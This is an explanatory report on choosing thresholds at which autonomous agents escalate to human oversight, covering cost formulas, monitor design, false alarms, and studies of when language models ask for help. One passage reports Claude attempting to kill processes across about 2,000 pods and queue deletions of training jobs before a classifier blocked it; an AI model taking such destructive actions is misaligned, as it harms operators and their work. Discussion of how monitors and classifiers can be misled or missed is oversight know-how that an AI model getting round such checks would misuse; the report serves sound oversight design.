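# Choosing thresholds that trigger human intervention in autonomous multi-agent systems

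## What does it mean for a group of agents to hand control to a human?

An autonomous multi-agent system is a set of robots or programs, called agents, that share an environment, affect one another and act without a person approving each action. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, describes an agent as something that can act independently, reacts to its environment and acts in pursuit of a goal. Delivery drones, driverless taxis and programs that write and run code can all meet that description. Large groups of agents that coordinate mainly through local interaction are called swarms.

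To hand control to a human, a group of agents needs a rule, stated in advance, for when the agents stop deciding and a person decides instead. Escalation means passing the decision, or just an alert, to the person. Intervention is whatever the person then does to change, pause or stop the agents. Such rules are much older than AI. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) traced supervisory control back to electromechanical controllers that held a variable within limits, as a home thermostat does, and described operators who could join the control loop by switching to manual. A plant operator who switched to manual took over one process. With a group of agents, it is less clear whether the person takes over one agent, the ten it works with, or all of them.

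In field exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held at urban training sites, a single "swarm commander" supervised up to 250 ground and aerial vehicles at once without steering any of them, according to Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. The commander picked a play, much as a quarterback does, adjusted it a little and left the vehicles to carry it out. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, estimated the commander's workload during the final exercise. It frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time, but the commander still completed the missions. "Single human" needs some qualification, because *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a swarm built for the same DARPA programme, describes a human team in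 five roles, including a swarm health engineer and field support staff.

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025) describes a healthcare software system in which AI agents sit in tiers and review the reasoning of agents at their own tier or below. The system moves a case up a tier based on preset rules, the assessed risk, an agent's stated confidence, an explicit flag or the outcome of an attempt at consensus. Under certain conditions, it passes the case to a human clinician.

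The rest of this report uses another example, in which the company and all its figures are invented. The company has 100 software agents that patch, restart and reconfigure its servers. Each agent takes 100 actions a day, for a total of 10,000, and two engineers watch over them.

### Why nobody can approve every action

If the two engineers had to approve all 10,000 actions in two eight-hour shifts (57,600 seconds), they would have under six seconds for each, even with no breaks and no other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem in real deployments, where agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. It adds that in groups, some failures arise between agents, as when one does not pass on information that another needs. An engineer who approves actions one at a time could miss such a failure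 because no single action looks wrong.

More staff would not solve the problem, because people pay less attention as prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The exact figures deserve caution, because the company was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check and the testers had no codebase of their own at stake. Testers who got through 50 prompts may also have approved prompts faster from the start. Even so, the result fits ordinary use, in which Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts.

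When an agent waits for a person's approval, it also delays the agents that depend on its results. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* predicts that this delay will grow with the number of agents.

### Three arrangements of oversight

Approval requires an agent to propose an action and wait until a person says yes. Watching lets the agents act without waiting while a person follows along and may step in. On-call oversight lets the agents run by themselves until a trigger brings someone in, so nobody has to follow along. Thresholds matter most for on-call oversight because the threshold determines whether a person hears of a problem at all.

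*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) borrows a causal distinction from Baum and Laux. A person is "in the loop" if the process can produce no output without that person's contribution, as when they must approve an action. A person is "on the loop" if they are outside the default chain of events but can prevent, modify or override what it produces, as when they watch the process. Agents hand over control in the fullest sense when a trigger moves a person from on the loop to in the loop. Until the trigger fires, the servers run without the engineers. If it then pauses an agent until an engineer answers, that one action cannot happen without her.

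Some systems only partly hand control to a human. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests from the vehicles rather than monitoring them continuously, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the driving system may reject the answer. The car formally keeps control, but the advice can still determine what it does. US accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

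People also drift from one arrangement to another without a designer deciding that they should. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, at around 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to be watching the agent work instead of approving each action.

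JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, favours approval (in the older terms it uses, "management by consent" rather than "management by exception") wherever time allows, because it keeps the operator engaged. Disengagement is a particular concern in on-call oversight, where the engineer who answers an alert has not been following the work. Mitchell and colleagues link this concern to what Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation: the more the machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over.

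But someone who gives consent hundreds of times a day is hardly engaged. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that continuous involvement would cancel the gains from automation, and that specific events should bring people in where their attention is most useful. Anthropic's data supports this, since users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval. Many of the plan rejections may reflect taste rather than danger. Still, people seem to think harder about larger questions, as they must for on-call oversight to work.

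### The parts of a trigger

Claude Code's auto mode has a simple but complete trigger for human intervention. A classifier (a separate model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked) judges the riskier actions before they run. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the software stops the agent and calls in the user, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

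Every trigger has five parts:

- The signal is a measured quantity that carries evidence about whether the system is working as intended. In Claude Code it is the classifier's verdict on each action.
- The threshold is the value of the signal at which the response changes. Here that is simply the verdict "block"; for a failure rate or a risk score it would be a number.
- Persistence is how long or how often the signal must cross the threshold before the trigger fires: three times running, or twenty times in a session.
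- Scope is the set of agents that the trigger covers, which may be one agent, a subgroup or all of them. Here it is the agent in one session.
- The response may be to notify a person, pause, return to a safe state (a condition that the system can hold without a person and without causing further harm) or terminate. Claude Code pauses and asks, and where it runs without an interface through which to ask, it terminates the process.

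The monitor, the component that reads signals and fires triggers, should be separate from the agents. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. At the invented company, a trigger might pause the agents working on a cluster of servers and alert an engineer if more than 5% of restarts on that cluster fail in each of three successive ten-minute periods.

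A trigger for human intervention can easily have the wrong scope. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic signals out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote assistant to confirm their choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company had set up these requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Each request may well have been sensible, but the trigger applied to one car at a time while the cause affected all of them. Waymo eventually responded across the whole fleet, telling its cars to pull over and park, and then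 returned them to their depots in waves.

The opposite mistake is to call a person about a problem with one agent when the group can handle it. If a drone drops out of a swarm mapping an area and the others can divide its patch among themselves, they don't need to alert anyone immediately. But if each drone has a fixed patch, losing one leaves a gap in the map.

### Four families of trigger

No single signal covers every way a group of agents can go wrong. According to *HECTOR* (2026), a paper on supervising robot fleets, no universal metric reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will stay sound once execution begins. The paper describes deciding when operators should step in as part of a central bottleneck. The triggers designers use fall into four families.

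Failure signals are quantities which suggest that the work is going badly or that an agent cannot handle its task. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, based on answers from seven driverless-vehicle companies, describes remote operators giving guidance when a vehicle is uncertain how to proceed. Uncertainty is only one such signal. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, requests for a human often coincided with higher confidence among the agents, so a trigger based on low confidence would have missed those cases.

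A deadline is missed when a reply or result has not arrived by the end of the waiting time. According to the Markey report, companies often design their vehicles to pull over if they cannot reach a remote operator in time. In that case, the delay comes from the human side or from the network between the vehicle and the operator.

Deadlock is a state in which each agent waits for another, so none can proceed. A related problem is conflict, where signals or instructions contradict each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society cites images from the San Francisco outage that show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a blockage may require freeing particular cars before others, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

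An attempted constraint violation is an action that would have broken a rule if it had not failed or been blocked. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a cluster runs software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs using hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran and nothing broke, but the people in charge would surely still want to know about the attempt.

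A single event can involve several families. The San Francisco outage led first to uncertainty at dark traffic signals, then to late replies, and finally to cars blocking one another.

### False alarms and misses

Triggers can err in two ways. A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but no intervention is needed. A miss occurs when intervention is needed but no trigger fires.

Suppose that the invented company's monitor gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts an engineer whenever the score reaches the threshold. Of the day's 10,000 actions, 20 call for intervention and 9,980 do not. Three possible thresholds might give these (invented) results:

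| Threshold | Real cases caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 70 | 16 | 4 | 300 |
| 50 | 19 | 1 | 2,000 |

Lowering the threshold can only add alerts, because every action that scores at least 90 also scores at least 70. Some of the added alerts will be real and others false. If *S* is the score and *t* is the threshold, the false-alarm rate is the probability that *S* ≥ *t* for an action that needs no intervention, and the miss rate is the probability that *S* < *t* for an action that does need it. As *t* falls, the false-alarm rate rises or stays the same, and the miss rate falls or stays the same. The company could avoid this trade-off only with a better signal. If every dangerous action scored higher than every harmless one, a threshold between the two groups would produce no errors. With the current signal, the choice of row depends on how bad a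 miss is compared with an interruption.

Anthropic has published figures for real actions. The classifier's fast first stage, which its engineers instructed to err on the side of blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first has flagged, reduced the share of harmless actions stopped to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions let through to 17%. This is not strictly the same as raising a threshold on one signal, since the second stage reasons at length before it answers, but it also results in fewer false alarms and more missed dangerous actions. The workload falls too, from 850 false alarms per 10,000 harmless actions to 40.

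Waiting for repeated blocks before calling the user also changes the balance between false alarms and delay. If mistaken blocks occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million runs of three actions. The real rate is probably higher, because an agent that retries nearly the same harmless step will probably be blocked again by the same mistake. A long enough session would reach the limit of twenty blocks through false alarms alone, since at 0.4% twenty mistaken blocks accumulate over about 5,000 harmless actions. Waiting for a third block also delays the call to the user. This does little harm in Claude Code, because the classifier has already blocked the first two attempts. Where nothing blocks the action, a rule that waits for the third occurrence accepts the damage from the first two.

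Misses are also harder to count than false alarms, because a miss produces no alert for an engineer to see. Anthropic's 17% figure comes from 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. For driverless vehicles, outsiders cannot count even the alarms, because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often their remote operators step in.

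## How high should a threshold be, given the costs of error and interruption?

The invented company cannot choose between risk-score thresholds of 90, 70 and 50 until it knows how bad a miss is compared with an interruption. To compare the two, it has to measure both in the same unit. Suppose it uses minutes of engineers' time, and that a wrong action takes 100 minutes to put right while a review takes 5. (These figures, like all the company's figures below, are invented.)

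### The basic rule

Start with a single agent that is about to reconfigure a server. Call the probability that it is right p, the cost of an error c_w and the cost of a review c_l. If the agent acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. If it escalates, the company pays c_l whether or not the agent was right. Assume for the moment that the engineer never makes mistakes. Escalating is then cheaper when

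(1 − p) × c_w > c_l

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

If an error loses 100 minutes and a review takes 5, the threshold is 0.95. An agent that is 97% likely to be right loses 3 minutes on average by acting, less than the review would take, so it should go ahead. At 90% it loses 10 minutes on average, so it should ask. Only the ratio of the two figures matters, so converting both to dollars at the same rate would give the same threshold. Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost.

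*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that 1 − c_l/c_w is the only threshold that minimises expected cost, provided that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match how often it turns out to be right. It also proves that a constant bias in those probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If an agent overstates its chance of being right by 0.05, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.90. A slightly misplaced threshold does little damage. If the agent wrongly keeps an action that is 94% likely to be right, it saves 5 minutes but loses an average of 6 to errors, so the company loses one minute on average. At 90%, the average loss is 5 minutes. Most of the language models tested in the paper were overconfident, so calibration matters in practice.

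Different actions need different thresholds. If a mistaken restart wastes 20 minutes and a mistaken deletion wastes 10,000, the thresholds are 0.75 for restarts and 0.9995 for deletions. The cost of an error can also depend on which answer the software gives. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. Its main scenario assigns a cost of 100 units to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the expert is always right, a prediction of "safe" should go to review when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "harmful" when it has more than a 33% chance.

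It also helps to estimate the probability before considering the costs. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four language-model code reviewers and found that thresholds worked worse on probabilities the models gave under a stated high cost of error than on those they gave under equal costs. The models may have already adjusted their probabilities for the high cost, so that applying the threshold counted it a second time.

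### When the reviewer can be wrong

Engineers make mistakes too. If the engineer is right with probability q, escalating costs c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, because the company pays for her time and sometimes for her error. Setting this equal to the cost of acting gives a threshold of q − c_l/c_w. For q = 0.9 and the same costs as before, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for an agent that hands its task to a stronger model, but the algebra is the same when the reviewer is a person.

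Escalation is worth less when the reviewer is weaker, because a review reduces the chance of error only from the agent's to the reviewer's. If an agent is 88% likely to be right, a perfect engineer would remove an expected 12 minutes of damage for 5 minutes of work, but an engineer who is right 90% of the time would remove only 2 minutes of damage. If the agent were 95% likely to be right, even a review that took no time would do harm, because the second engineer would be wrong twice as often as the agent. If q is no higher than c_l/c_w, review is never worthwhile. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states this limit for software that reads financial documents.

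Under this formula, the less reliable the engineers are, the less often the agents have to ask them, which appears to reward poor oversight. But the formula compares only acting and escalating, and leaves out the options of training the engineers or giving them more time. It also assumes that the engineer's answer replaces the agent's and that she is equally reliable on every action. An engineer who steps in only when she sees a clear mistake would do less harm than the formula implies.

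Yu and colleagues used simulated reviewers to test how reviewer error affects accuracy. The river model was right 93.05% of the time on the days that their rule sent for review, so they predicted that a reviewer would have to beat that figure to improve overall accuracy. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without review. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%, and reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%.

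But accuracy is the wrong measure when some errors cost far more than others. With reviewers who were right only 70% of the time, accuracy fell to 84.2%, but the cost also fell, from about 2.6 units a day without review to 1.56, because even these reviewers caught many of the expensive misses. (The 1.56 comes from a version of the rule that allowed for their unreliability.) Making the model quicker to declare a day harmful lowered the cost more, to 0.60, without any reviewers. The equivalent at the invented company would be to have an agent take the safer action when in doubt, which may cost less than asking an engineer who is often wrong.

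### The same rule for a monitor

A monitor usually has to work from evidence, such as an odd command or a burst of failed restarts, and a rough idea of how often danger occurs, rather than from a probability that the agent is right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, describes how to make decisions from this kind of information. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, explain that it separates sensitivity from the criterion, which a simple count of errors would mix together. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the signal's typical values when there is danger and when there isn't. The criterion is the observer's threshold, and moving it does not change sensitivity.

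The best criterion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the action is dangerous than if it is harmless. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, so the odds of danger before any evidence are 1 to 999. With a perfect reviewer, an alert is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 5/100, or odds of 1 to 19. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. To justify an alert, the ratio must therefore exceed 999/19, or about 53. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if the action is dangerous would raise the probability of danger only to about 2%, so the company should let the action run.

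When the signal is weak, the threshold that minimises expected lost time can miss most dangerous actions. Suppose the monitor's scores for harmless and dangerous actions follow bell curves of equal width. If the curves' centres are two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2), this threshold catches only 16% of the dangerous actions. If they are four apart, it catches 84%, with about the same number of false alarms. A company that finds 16% intolerable either needs a better signal or thinks a miss is worse than losing 100 minutes.

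The figure of 53 also depends on the engineer recognising dangerous actions. If she caught only 13.6% of those she reviewed, as the paid testers of Claude Code did, the evidence would have to be about 580 times more likely if the action were dangerous than if it were safe before an alert was worth five minutes of her time.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

At this rate, 10 of the company's 10,000 daily actions are dangerous. Suppose the monitor has a seemingly good record, catching 90% of dangerous actions and raising a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It will catch 9 of the 10 dangerous actions and also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The engineers will receive about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real, so the monitor's precision (the share of its alerts that are real) is about 8%.

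People who hear "90% caught, 1% false alarms" tend to expect far fewer of the alarms to be false, because they overlook how rare the danger is. This mistake is known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued that because break-ins to computer systems are rare, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that detects them. The University of Texas at Austin's *Intrusion Detection* gives an example in which 1% of traffic is an attack and the detector is right 90% of the time on both attacks and valid traffic. About 92% of its alarms are false. The company's monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 10%, but almost exactly the same share of its alarms are false, because the danger it looks for is ten times rarer.

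Is a precision of 8% too low? At these costs, no. The 109 alerts take 545 minutes to review and prevent 900 minutes of damage. But an average can hide a lot of bad alerts. If the scores again follow equal bell curves, the evidence behind an action that only just triggers an alert is about 7 times likelier under danger, far short of the 53 it needs. Raising the threshold until the weakest alerts reach 53 gives these (invented) daily figures:

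| | No monitor | 1% false alarms | Cheapest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught | 0 | 9 | 7.6 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 | 18.5 |
| Minutes spent on review | 0 | 545 | 131 |
| Minutes lost to misses | 1,000 | 100 | 240 |
| Total minutes | 1,000 | 645 | 371 |

The lowest-cost threshold misses more than twice as many dangerous actions, and its precision is 29%. The company should ask whether each additional alert is worth its cost, because alerts can be worthwhile on average long after additional ones no longer are.

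*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes acting on every signal as expensive and ignoring signals as making the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting instead. Waiting is attractive here because, by the company's figures, one alert about an agent means an 8% chance of danger, and a second would raise that to 89%, but only if it came from independent evidence. A second alert from the same evidence would add nothing.

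### When nobody agrees on the costs

All of this assumes the costs are known, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list as a limitation of their work. One manager may think a miss wastes an hour and another that it wastes a week.

Managers who disagree about how bad it is to miss a case may still choose the same threshold. Lowering the risk-score threshold from 90 to 70 adds 266 alerts (1,330 minutes of review) and catches six more real cases, so it is worthwhile if catching a case is worth more than about 222 minutes of review. Lowering it again to 50 adds 1,703 alerts (8,515 minutes) and catches three more cases, so it is worthwhile only if catching a case is worth more than about 2,838 minutes. If one manager values catching a case at 500 minutes and another at 2,000, both should choose 70.

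Published work uses the same approach. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares ways of combining two reports about a possible fault and plots each method's avoidable cost for every ratio of review cost to loss. Yu and colleagues varied the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500. Review by a perfect expert cost slightly more than full automation when a miss cost 5 units, 19% less when it cost 10 and 78% less when it cost 100. People who put the cost of a miss at 10 or more can therefore agree that some review is worthwhile on that river, if the reviewer is good enough.

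In other cases the chosen cost ratio largely determines the answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) tested a guard for coding agents on 125 mostly difficult actions. It set the cost of allowing an action that the guard should have blocked at 50 times that of a false alarm. The lowest-cost policy was to escalate almost everything, though Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change this result. Three simulated reviewers, all language models with different instructions, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky; the pragmatic one marked 87 as safe and the cautious one 45. If real engineers disagree as much, the probability that an action is wrong is as open to dispute as the cost of allowing it.

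If the company thinks several costs are possible and cannot tell which applies, it should average the costs before working out the threshold. Suppose that an error is equally likely to cost 10 minutes or 190. The average cost is 100 minutes, so the right threshold is still 0.95. Averaging the separate thresholds for the two costs, 0.5 and 0.974, would give about 0.74, which is too low. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) reports the same kind of gap in a model of someone who decides from the look of the sky whether to cycle or drive to work. The best criterion for average rain was not midway between those for light and heavy rain.

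Instead of naming a cost, the company could set a target, such as missing no more than 1% of dangerous actions. A tighter target can cost more to meet, so someone still has to decide whether it is worth the money. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), which combines AI scores with selective human checks, tightening the permitted error rate from 5% to 1% raised the cost from 714 units to 1,093, and tightening it to 0.01% raised the cost to 2,081.

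### When the costs change

The right threshold can vary with the time of day. At night, when a review means waking an engineer, it might cost the equivalent of 20 minutes, which lowers the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80. If a mistake during peak traffic costs 500, the threshold rises to 0.99. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of delaying other work, so a reviewer with a long queue should look only at riskier items. Shaikh recommends estimating the agent's chance of success separately from the costs, so that a change in costs requires recalculating the thresholds but not retraining anything.

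The basic rule also assumes that the agent must decide now. In Shaikh's simulation, an agent could receive up to 40 pieces of evidence about whether it would succeed, each carrying a small penalty compared with escalating. The best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 while more evidence was still to come, then jumped to 0.75 at the last step. A rule that ignored the value of waiting escalated 68% of tasks and got 93.4% right, whereas the best rule escalated 40% and got 96.0% right. The simulation was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the exact numbers mean little outside it. Waiting for more evidence seems sound for an agent that is still drafting a plan, but an agent that is halfway through deleting files cannot safely put off the decision.

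### When several agents' errors add up

Applying the rule to each action separately works when the total loss is the sum of the separate losses, but often it isn't. Suppose a service runs on three servers. The loss is 10 minutes if one server fails and 10,000 minutes if all three do. Three agents each install the same patch on one server, and each installation has a 5% chance of failing and taking down that server. Each agent calculates an expected loss of half a minute, far less than the 5 minutes a review would take, and goes ahead. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three servers is about 1 in 8,000, and the agents were right to proceed. But if the failures would come from a fault in the patch itself, all three servers would fail together, so the chance is 5% and the expected loss is 500 minutes. In that case, the company should have applied the rule once, to the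 patch, and had someone review it.

Errors also build up along a chain, so a job can fall well below the threshold even when every agent meets it. If the threshold is a 95% chance of getting a step right and each agent in a 20-step job just meets it, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time, assuming that the errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

### Irreversible harm and fixed prohibitions

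The expected-cost rule is weakest when an error could destroy something permanently. As c_w grows, the threshold approaches 1, and the agents have to escalate any action with the slightest chance of going wrong. At 10,000 actions a day, two engineers would again have to approve every action, which they cannot manage. If the reviewer is fallible, the threshold approaches q instead, so the agent should act alone whenever it is more reliable than she is, however terrible the error. Neither result is much help, and the best option is often one that the rule omits. For example, taking a snapshot before a deletion might reduce c_w from 100,000 minutes to 30, and the threshold from 0.99995 to 0.83.

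Where no snapshot is possible, a policy that minimizes expected cost can still end in disaster. Suppose that an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of a million minutes. Its expected cost is one minute, so under this policy the agent should skip a five-minute review. If all 10,000 daily actions were like this, the loss would occur about once every 100 days. If it put the company out of business, the time saved on reviews would not make up for it. The one-in-a-million figure would also be hard to check. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, it would take about three million such actions without an accident, or 300 days of work, to be 95% confident that the risk was no higher. Yu and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their risk model ranked errors better than the river model's own confidence did but led to costlier decisions, and they say that a longer record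 is needed to estimate risks near 1% reliably.

One alternative is a fixed prohibition, such as a rule that no agent may delete backups, however confident it is and whatever benefit it expects. Nobody then has to quantify the harm of losing the backups or trust a tiny probability, and an overconfident agent can't get around the rule by reporting a higher p. The prohibition will sometimes block a sensible deletion, which an engineer will then have to do herself. That seems acceptable for a small class of actions that are rarely necessary and impossible to undo.

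Even a prohibition needs a detection threshold, unless the company can enforce it by withholding permission. If the agents have no credentials for the backup store, for example, a ban on accessing it needs no monitor. But a ban on "destroying customer data" covers commands that nobody listed in advance, so the company has to decide how suspicious a command must look before a monitor blocks it. Treating the harm as infinitely bad does not give a workable threshold, because the monitor would then have to block every command that carried any suspicion. A company that blocks commands at a 1% probability of danger, when each block takes five minutes of an engineer's time, is acting as if letting a dangerous command through were as bad as losing 500 minutes of that time.

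## Can agents judge for themselves when to ask for help?

Under the cost rule, an agent escalates when its chance of being right falls below a threshold. In self-escalation, the agent estimates that chance itself and asks a person for help when the estimate is too low. This takes few extra resources, and the agent may have information about its own work that nobody else has, but it depends on good estimates.

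Suppose an agent at the invented company rates 1,000 restarts as 95% likely to succeed. If about 950 succeed, its confidence is calibrated at that level. If only 850 do, it is overconfident, and with a threshold of 0.95 it will still go ahead with all 1,000. At 100 minutes per error and 5 minutes per review, the company would lose less time by reviewing every restart.

Calibration isn't enough by itself. An agent that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% for every action is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't show which actions will fail. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that always reports 90% scores 0.09. One that reported 100% for its successes and 0% for its failures would score 0, the best possible.

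### How language models decide when nobody sets the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, two from each of four families, on recorded human decisions such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. In the first turn of each trial, the model read a case and predicted the outcome. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. In most trials the model also received a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Comparing cases with different figures in the hint showed how high the accuracy had to be before a model stopped escalating.

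Every model escalated less as the accuracy rose, but overall escalation rates differed widely. The researchers summarised each model by its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which a fitted line puts its escalation rate at 50%. The thresholds ran from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, by the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%. No threshold was wrong in itself, because these trials did not state the costs. But GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%, so a company that switches between models in the same family may greatly change, without meaning to, how often its agents call an engineer.

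To measure overconfidence, the researchers removed the hint and worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. This method is valid only if a model acts on its own unstated confidence as it would on a figure in a hint. Averages can also hide large errors in individual conditions. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one condition on toxic comments.

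DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the best threshold. They also let the models reason more before answering. The table shows the share of escalation decisions that matched the best policy.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
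| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change did much alone. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate, but it also made the model escalate less.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The trained model then made the right choice almost every time, including on a film preference dataset it had not trained on. Without the hint, the share of right choices fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy matters most. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%.

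So the training taught the model to apply a threshold but didn't make it better at estimating its own chance of success. The company could supply that estimate from its records, for example by telling an agent that 97% of similar restarts have worked. That would be harder for unusual jobs, where an agent most needs the estimate. The experiments also used known costs and predictions with only two possible answers, whereas an agent repairing a server can take many different actions.

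### Noticing that something is missing

Sometimes an agent should ask because its instructions are incomplete. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a set of 300 software and database tasks with three to five gaps or contradictions in each. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agents could put questions to a language model playing the part of a person, which answered only questions about the gaps.

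With complete information, four leading models of early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing information, they solved 5–39%. On the software tasks, the range fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The models failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, asking about 61% of the gaps, with just over half of its questions relevant. On software tasks, however, it asked about 35% of the gaps, and only about a quarter of its questions were relevant. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that asks sensible questions on database tasks will also do so on other kinds of tasks.

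Having agents ask all their questions before starting would not help much either, because most gaps become visible only once the work is under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%.

These success rates are probably lower than they would be in ordinary work, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Every task also had something missing, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents would ask an engineer unnecessary questions when the instructions were already complete. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward for asking relevant questions about real gaps. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the gains carried over between software and databases.

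### Asking partway through a task

If the need for help becomes clear only during the work, the agent must repeatedly choose between handing over now and continuing for one more step. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. Each extra step uses a few more resources but gives the agent more evidence about whether the task will succeed.

In Shaikh's version, the agent estimates its chance of success and updates the estimate at each step by Bayes' rule. The evidence might be how evenly a language model spreads its probability over possible next words, which is a rough sign of uncertainty. Suppose an agent starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and then shows a level of uncertainty that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones. The odds halve to 0.75 to 1, or a 43% chance. If it happens again, the odds halve again and the chance falls to 27%. The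 two-to-one ratio has to come from past runs with known results, because uncertainty alone doesn't mean failure. The calculation also treats each sign as independent evidence, which Shaikh acknowledges is false for real text, where one moment of uncertainty tends to follow another.

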